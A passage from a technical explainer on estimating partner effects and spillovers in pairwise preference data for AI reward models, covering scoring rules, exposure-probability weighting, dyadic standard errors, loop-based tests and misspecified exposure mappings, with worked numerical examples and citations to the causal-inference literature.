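They give three examples of F. The Borda score is an item's average probability of beating the other items. The Bradley-Terry projection converts the probabilities to log-odds and finds the scores whose differences best fit them by least squares, with every pair weighted equally. Rank centrality uses a hypothetical rater who moves from one item to another with a probability proportional to how often the second beats the first. An item's score is the long-run share of time the rater spends on it.

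These rules can give different results even when they use the same probabilities. To apply them to A, B, C and D, we need two more probabilities, so suppose A wins half of its direct comparisons with B, and C wins half of its direct comparisons with D.

| Rule | A's score | B's score | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda score | 58.3% | 58.3% | Tie |
| Bradley-Terry projection | 0.30 | 0.26 | A |
| Rank centrality | 26.8% | 27.4% | B |

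A comes first under the projection because log-odds give extra weight to its 80 per cent win rate against C. B comes first under rank centrality because it does better against D, which is a harder opponent than C, winning 47 per cent of its comparisons to C's 37 per cent. If the labels were separable, all three rules would put the responses in the same order.

None of the three scores requires the Bradley-Terry model to hold. The projection returns the model's scores when the model is right and still has a definite meaning when it is wrong. Frauen and colleagues draw on social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences, to point out that no ranking method is best by every criterion. Choosing F, like choosing Q, is therefore part of specifying which effect to estimate.

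### What separability adds

Separability matters most when we want to infer the result of a comparison that nobody has made. If the labels in the first table were separable, A's log-odds against B would equal A's log-odds against any third response minus B's log-odds against that same response. The results against C would then imply that A beats B 73 per cent of the time, while the results against D would imply 31 per cent. Because these figures conflict, we can find out how A does against B only by comparing them directly.

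A similar problem arises in medicine. Parnas, Even and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-based Conditional Treatment Effects and Policy Learning*, consider outcomes that doctors can rank but not easily put on a scale. For example, death is worse than a stroke, which is worse than a hospital stay. They write w(y|y′) for how well outcome y compares with outcome y′. Ideally, we would compare each patient's outcome under treatment with the same patient's outcome without it, but this is impossible because nobody can observe both.

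If w(y|y′) equals g(y) − g(y′) for some function g, the average comparison is the average of g among treated patients minus its average among untreated patients, and a randomised trial provides both. If w cannot be written this way, the average comparison depends on which outcomes belong to the same patient. Suppose a third of patients do badly, a third fairly and a third well, and these proportions are the same with and without treatment. The treatment might improve the outcomes of patients who would otherwise do badly or fairly by one step and make those who would otherwise do well do badly, which helps two-thirds of patients. It might equally do the reverse and harm two-thirds, and the trial data would look the same.

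Parnas and colleagues respond by comparing a treated patient with an independently drawn untreated patient who has the same recorded characteristics. In the example, the treated patient does better a third of the time, worse a third of the time and equally well otherwise, whichever story is true. A trial can estimate this partner-averaged effect, but it does not measure how many patients the treatment helps.

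For preference labels, separability changes what we can conclude from each effect.

| Effect | Needs separability? | What separability adds |
|---|---|---|
| Against one partner | No | The same log-odds advantage against every partner |
| Within an exposure | No | The same sign for every exposure |
| Partner-averaged | No | The same sign for every Q |
| Spillover | No | The same change in log-odds for every response |
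| Win rate | No | The same ranking under every Q that the responses share |
| Change of policy | No | No guarantee about the sign |
| AMCE of a feature | No | No guarantee about the sign |
| Score difference, r(A) − r(B) | Yes | – |

A higher-scoring response has a better chance of winning than a lower-scoring one against any given partner, so the partner-averaged effect has the same sign however the partners are weighted. Its size in percentage points still depends on the partner, as in the earlier Bradley-Terry example.

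The two rows without a guarantee involve averages over different texts. A policy produces both good and bad responses, and the steady and uneven chatbots described earlier swapped ranks when the baseline changed, even though the labels on each prompt were separable. Similarly, headings might raise the score of a long answer and lower the score of a short one. Their AMCE would then depend on how many answers are long, whichever responses they were paired with. Its sign is guaranteed only if headings also move every response's score in the same direction.

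Some researchers assume a model to get quantities that do not depend on the opponent. *Learning Preferences from Conjoint Data* (Acharya, Hainmueller and Xu, 2026) fits a logit model of choice in which a neural network lets preferences vary with respondents' characteristics, and uses it to estimate quantities such as willingness to pay, which the AMCE cannot provide. In a standard model of this kind, each respondent gives every option a utility and the log-odds of a choice equal the difference between two utilities, so each person's labels are separable by assumption. A Bradley-Terry reward model makes the stronger assumption that one set of scores applies to everyone.

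## How are partner effects estimated and tested?

The effects of a single response are calculated from win probabilities, but a dataset contains only win and loss labels for the pairs a developer chose to show. A developer who knows the pairing rule can weight those labels to estimate the effects. Detecting a partner effect also requires a closed loop of comparisons, with enough labels on each comparison. We assume that the exposure mapping is correct and that every response has some chance of each exposure. The second assumption can fail when one model writes both responses.

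### Weighting by exposure probabilities

In the earlier example, A and B tie if each is paired with C and D equally often. A seemed to lead B by 12 points when the developer paired A mostly with C and B mostly with D.

Weighting the labels can correct for an uneven mix of partners. Each label's weight is its partner's target share of comparisons divided by that partner's actual share. Suppose the target is an even split between C and D, but A met C 90 per cent of the time. A's labels against C then get a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and those against D get 0.5/0.1, or 5. A won 80 per cent of its comparisons with C and 45 per cent of those with D, so its weighted win rate is (80 + 45)/2, or 62.5 per cent. The same calculation for B also gives 62.5 per cent.

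With an exposure mapping, the weights depend on the probability that the pairing rule gives a response each exposure. Suppose a prompt has 100 responses, 40 long and 60 short, and the developer splits them into 50 pairs at random. Of a long response's 99 possible partners, 39 are long, so it gets a long partner with probability 39/99. For a short response, the probability is 40/99. Li and colleagues call this pairing method random partitioning and warn that it can, by chance, leave too few units with the exposure of interest.

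They prefer to fix the number of groups of each type in advance. For example, the developer might make 15 pairs of two long responses, 10 mixed pairs and 25 pairs of two short ones. Each long response then has a 3/4 probability of being paired with a long one (30 of 40), and each short response has a 1/6 probability (10 of 60).

For a more complicated rule, the developer can simulate it many times and count how often each response receives each exposure. Aronow and colleagues do this for a network of ten people, two of whom receive a treatment at random. In 30 simulated draws, a person's chance of neither being treated nor having a treated friend ranged from 13 to 42 per cent, mainly because some people had more friends than others.

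The Horvitz-Thompson estimator divides each outcome by the probability of the exposure that produced it:

average outcome at exposure e = (1/N) × Σ Yᵢ / πᵢ(e), summed over the units i that received e.

Here N is the number of units, Yᵢ is the outcome of unit i, and πᵢ(e) is the probability that unit i receives exposure e. The estimator is unbiased because a unit with a one-in-four chance of the exposure enters the sum a quarter of the time and has a weight of four when it does.

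Suppose long responses score one Bradley-Terry point more than short ones and the 100 responses are otherwise alike. A long response then beats a long partner 50 per cent of the time, and a short response does so 27 per cent of the time. The 40 responses that met a long partner have an average win rate of 44 per cent, because 30 of them are long. Horvitz-Thompson weights of 4/3 for the long responses and 6 for the short ones lower this average to 36 per cent, which is what we would expect if all 100 responses faced a long partner.

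In this design the weights always add up to 100. If the number of mixed pairs varied by chance and was 14 instead of 10, the weights would add up to 119, but the Horvitz-Thompson formula would still divide by 100. The Hájek estimator divides by the sum of the weights, so its estimated win rate cannot exceed 100 per cent. It is slightly biased, but its estimates usually vary less. In a simulation by Aronow and colleagues with 400 people and a true effect of 58, the standard deviation of the estimates was 45 for Horvitz-Thompson and 37 for Hájek, which had a bias of 1.3.

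### Predicting the missing comparisons

Outcome regression predicts the results of comparisons that nobody made. The developer fits a model to predict the winner from the prompt and both responses, applies it to every pair of interest, and averages the predictions over the chosen partner distribution.

A logistic regression with one coefficient per response is the Bradley-Terry model, which sets every partner effect to zero regardless of the data. Estimating partner effects requires interaction terms for combinations of response and partner. Li and colleagues show that when a university fixes the number of rooms of each type, a regression with interactions between a student's admission route and those of the roommates gives exactly the same estimates as comparing group averages. They point out that many earlier studies of peer effects left these interactions out, and that random assignment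 does not justify doing so if roommates affect different students differently.

Frauen and colleagues combine prediction with weighting. Their debiased estimator works as follows:

1. Split the prompts into several groups.
2. For each group, use the other groups to train a model that predicts the label for any pair. If the developer doesn't know how likely each pair was to receive a label, train a second model to predict that.
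3. For each prompt in the group left out, calculate the desired score, such as a win rate, from the predicted probabilities.
4. Correct the score using the recorded labels. For each one, subtract the prediction from the label, divide by the probability that the pair received a label, and multiply by how much the score changes when that pair's win probability changes.
5. Average the corrected scores over all prompts, and use their spread to calculate a confidence interval.

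In symbols,

estimate = average over prompts of { F(μ̂) + Σ J × (label − μ̂) / π̂ },

where F is the rule that turns win probabilities into scores, μ̂ is the predicted win probability, π̂ is the probability that the pair received a label, and J is the multiplier from step 4. The sum covers the labelled pairs.

Suppose the model predicts that A beats C 70 per cent of the time, when the true rate is 80, and correctly predicts that A beats D 45 per cent of the time. If C and D are equally common, the predicted win rate is 57.5 per cent. In the recorded labels, A beats C 10 points more often than predicted. Since C makes up half the partners, the correction adds 5 points, which gives the true win rate of 62.5 per cent.

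In simulations with 1,000 to 3,000 observations, Frauen and colleagues calculated intervals that should contain the true scores 95 per cent of the time. The intervals contained them in 85 to 97 per cent of runs with the correction and in 5 to 20 per cent without it. On 32,980 prompts from Chatbot Arena, the correction changed the scores of 20 chatbots only modestly, but the uncorrected intervals had almost no width, so a developer who relied on them would treat tiny differences between chatbots as certain.

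The developer can also give the prediction model a machine judge's verdicts as input. Accurate verdicts reduce the error, and the human labels limit the error from inaccurate ones. However, the method works poorly for pairs that the developer almost never shows, because dividing by a very small probability makes the estimate unstable.

### How much information a comparison carries

A table with one row per response records each comparison twice, once as a win and once as a loss. Software that treats these rows as independent will report a standard error about 30 per cent too small. The 15 pairs of long responses in the earlier design are an extreme case. Their 30 rows contain exactly 15 wins whatever the annotators choose, so they carry no information about how often long responses beat long partners on average. The developer should keep one row per pair or tell the software which rows come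 from the same pair.

Two comparisons that share a response can also depend on each other. If A is better than its recorded features suggest, it will tend to beat both C and D by more than a model predicts. *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data* (Aronow, Samii and Assenova, 2013) describes the same problem in data on pairs of countries, where a change of leader in one country can affect its relations with all the others. Ordinary clustering divides the data into separate groups and allows any dependence within a group. In the country data, each country has its own cluster, and the clusters overlap because a pair such as France and Germany belongs to both countries' clusters.

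Their variance estimator multiplies the residuals (observed outcomes minus the model's predictions) of every two pairs that share a member and includes these products in the variance. In their simulations, standard errors that ignored shared members were far too small, while their own became reliable at about 50 to 100 units. They also extend the method to logistic regression, so it can be used for wins and losses. *Inference with Dyadic Data* (2015) credits Fafchamps and Gubert with first proposing this kind of estimator in 2007 and gives conditions under which the usual t-statistic is approximately normal. Another approach is to model the dependence directly. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) reviews extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models, with an emphasis on dependent comparisons.

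The choice of cluster depends on whether the developer wants to draw conclusions about only the responses A, B, C and D or about others like them. If only these four matter and each label comes from a different annotator, the labels are independent, because A's quality is a fixed part of the win probabilities. If the four are a sample of possible responses, the labels from comparisons that include A are correlated, because they all depend on how good the sampled A happened to be. Reward-model datasets compare only responses to the same prompt, so clustering on the prompt puts all comparisons that share a response in the same cluster.

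| Conclusions about | Labels per annotator | Cluster on |
|---|---|---|
| These particular responses | One | Nothing, with one row per pair |
| These particular responses | Several | Annotator |
| Prompts and responses in general | One | Prompt |
| Prompts and responses in general | Several | Prompt and annotator |
| Chatbots in general, compared on many prompts | One | Each chatbot and each prompt |

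Li and colleagues argue that their roommate study needs no clustering by room, because only the room assignment is random and any two students could have been placed in different rooms. They treat each student's grade under each exposure as a fixed number. Their argument does not apply to a forced choice, where one response's outcome determines its partner's.

### The four-cell test

To look for a partner effect, a developer can take two versions of a response, such as one with headings and one without, and compare each with the same two partners, which gives four cells.

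| | Against C | Against D |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 80% (log-odds 1.39) | 45% (log-odds −0.20) |
| B wins | 60% (log-odds 0.41) | 65% (log-odds 0.62) |
| A's advantage over B | 0.98 | −0.82 |

The contrast is 0.98 − (−0.82) = 1.80. If the labels were separable, it would be zero apart from sampling error.

A log-odds estimated from n independent labels with win probability p has a variance of about 1/(n × p × (1 − p)). With 200 labels in each cell, the four variances are 0.031, 0.021, 0.020 and 0.022. The standard error of the contrast is the square root of their sum, 0.094, or about 0.31. The contrast is nearly six standard errors from zero, and its 95 per cent confidence interval is 1.2 to 2.4.

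Smaller partner effects take many more labels to detect. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a contrast of 0.5 when all the win rates are near 50 per cent, a developer would need about 500 labels per cell, or 2,000 in total. Halving the contrast again would quadruple the number. The developer should assign annotators to cells at random and show each response on the left half the time.

The four comparisons form a loop from A to C, C to B, B to D and D back to A. The log-odds around the loop add up to the same 1.80, so this is the cycle test with four responses. Three responses would also form a loop, but annotators would then have to compare A directly with B. If B is an edited copy of A, annotators who see both might notice a difference that they would otherwise overlook.

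Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, combine all the loops in a larger dataset into one test. Like Xing's test of the chatbot votes, it adds up the squared gaps between the observed results and those predicted by the best-fitting scores, weighting each pair by its number of comparisons. In their simulations, it detected departures from the model much more often than the classical Kendall-Smith test. Their main results are for numerical outcomes, such as the points margin in a basketball game, but they also discuss an extension to wins and losses. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) studies a test for the Bradley-Terry model itself.

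Singh and Davidov also prove that their test has no power when the compared pairs form no loop, as in a dataset where each prompt has two responses and each response has its own score.

### Why one yes-or-no feature is not enough

A developer might try to save effort by comparing responses that differ only in whether they have headings. Suppose the responses are otherwise exchangeable, meaning that swapping two responses with the same heading status would not change how often either wins. Then each response wins half the time when both have headings or neither does. The only unknown is *a*, the log-odds that a response with headings beats one without.

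| | Partner has headings | Partner has no headings |
|---|---|---|
| Response has headings | 0 | a |
| Response has no headings | −a | 0 |
| Advantage of headings | a | a |

The advantage is *a* in both columns, so the contrast is zero whatever annotators think of headings. Even if they noticed headings only when the other response had none, the table would look the same. Scoring responses with headings *a* and the others 0 always fits the table perfectly.

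Ham and colleagues build the same restriction into their model of conjoint choices. When position has no effect, the interaction between the two profiles must be zero if they share a level of an attribute and must change sign if they swap levels. With two levels, this leaves one free interaction value, which a score difference can represent.

A feature with three levels avoids the problem. For example, short, medium and long responses give three mixed pairs but only two free scores, so their log-odds can fail the cycle test. Adding a second yes-or-no feature also works, because headings and factual accuracy together define four kinds of response, with six mixed pairs but only three free scores. The developer could then find out whether headings help less against an accurate partner than against an inaccurate one.

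### Randomisation tests

A randomisation test calculates its p-value from the assignment rule rather than from a formula for the standard error. If roommates had no influence, each student would have earned the same grades in any room. A researcher can therefore use a computer to reassign the students to rooms many times by the same rule, leave their grades unchanged, and count how often the reassigned data show a difference at least as large as the real one.

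Comparing two exposures out of several is harder. The hypothesis that a student does equally well with zero or three roommates of a certain type implies nothing about students who had one or two. Basse and colleagues therefore use only the students who had one of the two exposures, whom they call focal units. They also show that shuffling exposures freely can produce combinations that no room assignment could create. For example, a shuffle might give each of three students of one type exactly one roommate of that type, but three people cannot be split into pairs. Shuffling exposures only among students of the same type solves this problem for suitable designs, including the dormitory assignment.

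They applied the test to 156 male informatics students at the Chinese university. Having three roommates admitted by exam instead of none changed grades by an estimated 0.32 points (p = 0.03, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.05 to 0.65). Only nine students had three such roommates, so the evidence is limited. The difference was not significant at the 5 per cent level within either admission group, although Li and colleagues had found it significant in both using a large-sample approximation.

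In a second application, company managers in China met regularly in randomly formed groups. Small manufacturing firms had lower sales when their managers met a mix of large and small firms than when they met only small ones (p = 0.03). Large firms showed no clear effect of a mixed group (p = 0.36). The original study, which used a linear model and the average size of the other firms, had found no overall effect in the same subset.

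This test would detect ordinary spillover if it were applied directly to preference labels. Separable labels also have this spillover, so reshuffling partners while keeping the labels fixed does not show what separable labels would look like. Xing's test of the chatbot votes avoided this problem by simulating new labels from a fitted Bradley-Terry model.

Ham and colleagues use randomisation to test whether an attribute affects choices in any way. They fit a logistic regression that selects among many possible interactions, then add up the squared effects involving the attribute, including its interactions with the other profile and with the respondent's characteristics. They redraw the attribute from the distribution used in the experiment, keep everything else fixed, and refit the model. Repeating this 2,000 times gives a p-value that is valid even if the regression is wrong.

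The immigration experiment gave evidence that respondents treated Mexican and European immigrants differently (p = 0.042), but a test based on the average marginal component effect did not detect this (p = 0.27). In the survey on congressional candidates, gender mattered (p = 0.03), although a comparable test of average effects gave p = 0.40. Averaging hid effects that differed between candidates or respondents.

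Neither result establishes a partner effect. The test can reject its null hypothesis whenever an attribute matters, including when it adds a fixed bonus to a profile's score. In the immigration data, the largest interactions were with other attributes of the same immigrant, such as education. In the candidate data, they involved the candidate's party and the respondent's party or interest in politics. These interactions can occur even if each respondent gives every profile a score that doesn't depend on the other profile.

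### Repeated labels from one annotator

Pooling labels from annotators with different tastes can produce what looks like a partner effect in the four-cell test too. In the example, some mix of annotators, each with a fixed ranking of A, B, C and D, would reproduce all four win rates exactly.

To rule this out, the developer could have each annotator judge all four pairs. If each annotator's labels are separable, the loop in which A beats C, C beats B, B beats D and D beats A should be as common as its reverse, however much the annotators' tastes differ, as with cycles of three.

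If every annotator had the win probabilities in the table, the first loop would have a probability of 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.55, or 0.114, and the reverse 0.20 × 0.60 × 0.35 × 0.45, or 0.019. Among 200 annotators, we would expect about 23 to produce the first loop and 4 the reverse. If the loops were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about three times in 10,000. Comparing the loops would leave out the other 173 annotators, so this test needs more labels than the pooled test to reach the same precision.

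The comparison also requires that annotators' earlier choices do not affect their later ones. Ham and colleagues tested for such carryover in both conjoint experiments and found no clear evidence of it (p = 0.12 and 0.97), nor of fatigue (p = 0.45 and 0.66). But their respondents saw new random profiles in each task, whereas an annotator who judges all four pairs sees every response twice and may remember the earlier choice. Placing unrelated prompts between the four comparisons would reduce that risk.

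## What is estimated when the summary of the partner is wrong?

When an exposure mapping leaves out a feature of the partner that matters, the usual estimators still measure how often a response wins against each group of partners, averaged over the mix of partners that the design produces. More labels usually bring the estimate closer to that average, though this can fail if the mapping misdescribes many partners in the same way. Even a precise estimate can mislead, because a difference in win rate against long and short partners may have nothing to do with length.

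### An effect of length when length does nothing

Suppose response A wins 70 per cent of its comparisons with factually incorrect partners and 30 per cent of those with correct ones, whatever the partner's length. The developer records only whether the partner is long or short. In the dataset, 80 per cent of the long partners are correct, compared with 40 per cent of the short ones. A's win rates are then:

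- against long partners, 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38
- against short partners, 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.54

The "effect of a longer partner" is 0.38 − 0.54 = −0.16. The annotators care only about accuracy, but the developer might conclude that long partners impress them. If correctness were unrelated to length, with 60 per cent of both long and short partners correct, A would win 46 per cent of the time against each group and the effect would be zero.

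Sävje calls this kind of difference an expected exposure effect. In symbols,

ȳᵢ(d) = E[yᵢ(Z) | Dᵢ = d]

τ(a, b) = average over all units of [ȳᵢ(a) − ȳᵢ(b)].

Z is the random assignment that determines each response's partner, and Dᵢ is the exposure that response i receives. The first line is the expected outcome at exposure d, as before, and the second compares two exposures. If the mapping is correct, τ is the ordinary effect of the exposure.

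We can split the difference into two parts:

difference = effect of length at equal accuracy + (gap in share correct) × (effect of correctness)

−0.16 = 0 + (0.8 − 0.4) × (0.3 − 0.7).

Michael Leung derives a similar split for social networks in *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects Using Exposure Contrasts*. Leung compares the second part to omitted-variable bias, the error that arises when a regression leaves out something correlated with the variable of interest.

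The second part can outweigh the first. If annotators disliked long partners, A might win 5 percentage points more often against a long partner than against an equally accurate short one. A would then win 43 per cent of the time against long partners (0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.75), still 11 points less than against short ones. As an estimate of the effect of the partner's length, this difference would have the wrong sign.

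### Mappings that are too coarse or too fine

Aronow and Samii proved that when a mapping is too coarse, the expected value of the Horvitz-Thompson estimator for each unit is a weighted average of the unit's outcomes under all assignments that produce the exposure. Each assignment's weight is its probability divided by the probability of the exposure. If A is paired with a long correct partner 40 per cent of the time and a long incorrect one 10 per cent of the time, the weights are 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, as in the calculation above.

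Aronow and colleagues measured the trade-off between coarse and fine mappings in their simulated network. People in the network responded only to their own treatment and that of their direct contacts, and treating everyone instead of nobody would raise outcomes by 58.1 on average.

| What the mapping records | Bias | Standard deviation | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own treatment only (too coarse) | −23.3 | 19.1 | 30.1 |
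| Also direct contacts (correct) | 1.3 | 36.7 | 36.7 |
| Also contacts of contacts (too fine) | 3.9 | 44.1 | 44.3 |

The coarse mapping missed 40 per cent of the effect, yet its estimates were closest to the truth overall because they varied much less. That advantage would disappear in a large enough sample, since more data reduce the variation but not the bias. When spillovers were negative, the coarse mapping's estimates averaged about twice the true effect of 14.5.

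Bias here means distance from the effect of treating everyone. The coarse estimate is much closer to the expected exposure effect of a person's own treatment when about a tenth of the others receive it.

### When specification errors cancel

Sävje defines a unit's specification error as its actual outcome minus its expected outcome at the same exposure:

εᵢ = yᵢ(Z) − ȳᵢ(Dᵢ).

If the outcome is A's chance of winning, its expected value against a long partner is 0.38. The error is −0.08 when the partner is correct and +0.32 when it is incorrect. Four in five long partners are correct, so the errors average to zero, as they do at every exposure by construction. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator is therefore unbiased for the expected exposure effect no matter how poor the mapping is, as long as every unit can receive both exposures.

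An unbiased estimator can still be far off in a single dataset. Sävje proves an upper limit on its variance with three parts. The first is inversely proportional to the number of units. The second depends on how closely the units' exposures move together, and the third on how closely their specification errors do. If the second and third parts also shrink towards zero as the dataset grows, the estimator is consistent, meaning it converges to the expected exposure effect. These specification errors can be large, as long as they are only weakly related across units.

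The standard deviation of the errors against long partners is 0.16. If every two errors have correlation c, the average of n errors has variance

0.16² × [1/n + (1 − 1/n) × c].

If specification errors are uncorrelated across comparisons, they typically move the average of 1,000 comparisons by half a percentage point. If their correlation is 0.1, they typically move the average by 5 points even with 10,000 comparisons, as much as they would with only ten independent comparisons.

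Sävje distinguishes two sources of such dependence. The first arises only when each unit's exposure helps predict the other's outcome, even after we account for the other's own exposure. In a vaccine trial, a carrier who never shows symptoms can make a neighbour ill, so the carrier's exposure helps predict the neighbour's symptoms. But the neighbour's exposure doesn't help predict the carrier's symptoms, because the carrier never has any, so the pair adds nothing to this kind of dependence.

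In the second, something affects many units at once. A vaccine trial might be so large that some assignments produce herd immunity and others don't. We can learn almost nothing about which has happened from whether one household received the vaccine. But if the trial does reach herd immunity, nearly everyone is healthier than we would predict from their household's exposure, so the errors are all in the same direction.

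### One model and one judge

The perfectly opposed outcomes of the two responses in a pair don't violate weak dependence, because each response has only one partner. Among 1,000 responses there are 499,500 possible pairs, and only 500 of them are compared. A source of dependence that many comparisons share is a much greater threat to the assumption.

Suppose one model writes all the long partners for a prompt about a historical date. The developer picked this model at random from a large collection in which 80 per cent know the date. If the chosen model knows it, all the long partners are correct and A wins 30 per cent of the time. If it doesn't, A wins 70 per cent. The expected win rate over the random choice of model is still 38 per cent, but collecting more labels will not bring the estimate close to it.

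As with the choice of cluster, the conclusion changes if the developer wants to know only about this model, because the model's knowledge of the date is then part of the target. The developer can estimate A's win rate against the model's long responses precisely, but can't assume that the result holds for another model's responses.

The same problem arises when a machine judge has a hidden bias toward bullet points, which might lead it to favour long partners because they contain more of them. If the developer wants to learn about that judge, the estimate should include the bias. If the judge stands in for annotators in general, the bias affects every label, and collecting more labels from the same judge won't average it out. Human annotators could develop a similar shared bias if an early discussion of hard cases leads the whole team to penalise unsourced claims.

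Weak dependence is most plausible when the data cover many prompts, the developer draws partners separately from many models, and many annotators work independently. With 1,000 prompts and ten comparisons on each, fewer than one in a thousand pairs of comparisons share a prompt, so errors specific to a prompt do little harm. But if five models supply the partners equally often, a fifth of all pairs of comparisons share a source model, and adding prompts doesn't change that. When errors depend on the source model or the judge, the number of models or judges matters more than the number of labels.

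Sävje shows that when the summary is wrong, the usual variance estimate, and so the ordinary standard error, can be too small because it misses dependence between specification errors. One remedy is to identify the pairs of units whose errors might be related and use a more cautious variance formula for them. In preference data, these pairs would include comparisons that share a source model or judge. Data from only one model and one judge cannot show how much the result would change with others.

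The usual confidence interval of about two standard errors on either side of the estimate also needs stronger conditions than consistency does. As a last resort, Sävje suggests using 4.47 standard errors instead. This gives at least 95 per cent coverage whatever the shape of the estimator's distribution, but it still requires a reliable standard error.

### Influence from outside the mapping

Xu and Forastiere (2026), in *Higher-order Spillover Effects Under Partial Interference*, distinguish two ways a mapping can be wrong. It can leave out units that affect the outcome, as a mapping for preference labels would if it ignored the pairs an annotator saw earlier. It can also include the right units but summarise them badly, as it would if it recorded the partner's length when the partner's accuracy matters.

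They show that in either case the estimate is a weighted average of outcomes under the true exposures. Suppose a person responds to the treatment of friends and of friends' friends, but the researcher records only the friends' treatments. If the two groups' treatments are independent, the estimate is a genuine effect of treating friends, averaged over the treatments of friends' friends. If they are correlated, the estimate mixes the two influences, as the −0.16 mixes length with correctness.

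Xu and Forastiere warn that variables that are independent by design can still be correlated in a finite sample. Suppose a developer draws 50 long and 50 short partners from groups in which 60 per cent of partners are correct. The share of correct partners will typically differ by about 10 points between the two samples, and that difference alone would move the apparent effect of length by about 4 points. These imbalances cancel over repeated draws, but a developer has only one dataset.

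Leung instead allows a mapping to miss distant people, as long as they have little influence. Let γ(K) be an upper bound on how much, on average, people more than K steps away can change a person's outcome. An effect based on everyone within K steps then differs from an average of genuine individual effects by at most 2γ(K). This approach allows chains of influence, where one person's behaviour changes a friend's and the friend's changes someone else's. Simple exposure mappings usually rule out such chains.

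For an annotator, distance could be the number of pairs since an earlier comparison. Suppose the previous pair can shift A's chance of winning by up to 4 points, and that this limit halves with each earlier pair. A mapping that covers only the current pair leaves out up to 8 points of influence in total, so the estimated effect could be off by as much as 16 points. If the mapping also covers the two previous pairs, the remaining influence is at most 2 points and the error at most 4.

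The result requires the baseline exposure to fix everything relevant within the recorded range. "No treated neighbours" meets this requirement because it fixes every neighbour's treatment, but "short partner" doesn't, because a short partner can be right or wrong. Leung's approach can therefore limit the error from earlier comparisons, but it can't correct for a mapping that omits the partner's accuracy.

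### Does the estimate answer a causal question?

Auerbach, Auerbach and Tabord-Meehan (2024), in *Exposure effects are not automatically useful for policymaking*, accept Sävje's mathematics but doubt that the resulting effects are very useful. In their example, a police department randomly assigns extra officers to city blocks. Each officer removes two crimes from a block, but both crimes move to other blocks, so the policy prevents none. If the department's list of nearby blocks omits the blocks where the crimes went, it will estimate a spillover of zero and conclude that each officer prevents two crimes.

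In Auerbach and colleagues' model, a misspecified spillover effect is a weighted sum of the true spillovers. The weights are never negative, but they need not add up to one and may be large for some blocks and zero for others. Without further assumptions, the misspecified effect can have almost any size or sign. Auerbach and colleagues still find it useful because a nonzero effect is evidence that some spillover exists, and because the effect has the same sign as the true spillovers if they all share one.

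Leung shows that an estimated effect can have the wrong sign even in a randomised trial. In each group of four, person 1 is always treated, along with either persons 2 and 3 or person 4 alone. Person 1's outcome is 1.5 in the first case and 2 in the second, so having two treated neighbours appears worse than having one. Yet treating a second neighbour while keeping the first treated always raises person 1's outcome. The trial doesn't include that comparison, because person 4 is never treated when persons 2 and 3 are.

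Sävje defends expected exposure effects by comparing them with average treatment effects. Researchers once commonly assumed that a treatment had the same effect on everyone. When they dropped this assumption, they kept the average effect as their target, although it hides differences between people. An expected exposure effect likewise averages over whatever the mapping omits.

Sävje (2024), in *Rejoinder*, also answered an earlier version of Leung's argument about signs. According to Leung, Sävje proved that the estimated effect must have the right sign if every assignment with one exposure gives a unit a better outcome than every assignment with the other. Leung replies that this condition is often too strong to be useful. In the length example, it would require A to do worse against every long partner than against every short one. But A does better against a long incorrect partner than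 against a short correct one, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

For preference data, the answer depends on what the developer plans to change. If the developer replaces short partners with long ones from the same pool, A's win rate will fall by 16 points, which is a causal effect of re-pairing. If the developer instead pads the short partners, A's win rate won't change. The critics are right that "the effect of a longer partner" suggests padding, and that most decisions about length are of that kind. But Sävje's quantity does measure the effect of re-pairing, as long as the pool keeps the same mix of correct and incorrect partners.

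### Checking a mapping

The most direct check is to record the suspected feature, here whether the partner is correct, and compare partners that match on it. The developer would compare long correct partners with short correct ones, and long incorrect partners with short incorrect ones. Within each comparison, A wins equally often against long and short partners, so the apparent effect of length disappears. With 500 labels against long partners and 500 against short ones, the standard error is about 3.1 points for the original difference and 3.2 points after matching on correctness. Adding one important feature therefore barely increases the standard error here, although adding many would leave too few labels in each group.

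If nobody has recorded accuracy, the developer can change the design. One option is to add filler to a random half of the partners without altering their facts, which makes length independent of correctness. Another is to collect labels under two mixes of partners. A's win rate against long partners would be 38 per cent when 80 per cent of them are correct and 46 per cent when 60 per cent are. If length described the partner completely, the two rates would be equal. An 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference requires about 600 labels against long partners under each mix. The impossibility result of Gao and colleagues does not rule out this kind of test, which checks for one suspected omission.

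Some summaries give misleading comparisons even when the features are independent. Leung gives an example in which a person's own treatment adds 3 to an exposure score and each neighbour's adds 2. A score of 4 means an untreated person with two treated neighbours, while a score of 3 means a treated person with none. No treatment in the example lowers anyone's outcome, yet the average outcome is lower at a score of 4 than at 3, even with independent assignment. A developer who combined a partner's length, headings and accuracy into one index could have the same problem.

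When new labels are too expensive, the developer can calculate how strong an omitted feature would have to be to overturn the result. In the earlier formula, the feature's contribution is the difference in how common it is among long and short partners, multiplied by its effect on A's win rate. To explain the whole −0.16, a difference of 40 points would need an effect of 40 points, and a difference of 20 would need an effect of 80. If the developer is confident that neither the difference nor the effect exceeds 50 points, the feature can contribute at most 25 points in either direction. The effect of length at equal accuracy then lies between −41 and +9 points, so the data don't establish that longer partners are harder to beat.

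Weinstein and Nevo (2024), in *Causal inference with misspecified network interference structure*, develop similar checks for networks. They prove that the largest possible bias depends on how much the exposure probabilities under the assumed network differ from those under the true one. They also propose a probabilistic bias analysis, in which researchers specify how the recorded network might differ from the true one and examine how those errors would change the estimate. A developer could do the same for an imperfect fact-checker, though the result would depend on the assumed error rates.

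Weinstein and Nevo offer an estimator for researchers with several candidate networks that uses all of them and is unbiased if any one is correct. Its variance can be higher, depending on how many networks there are and how much they differ. The idea could help a developer who has two fact-checkers and doesn't know which to trust. If one of them is always right, every verdict they share is right, so the developer could estimate the effect of a partner's correctness from only the comparisons on which the two agree. This would mean discarding the labels on all the other comparisons.

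## Which partners does a response meet when one model writes both?

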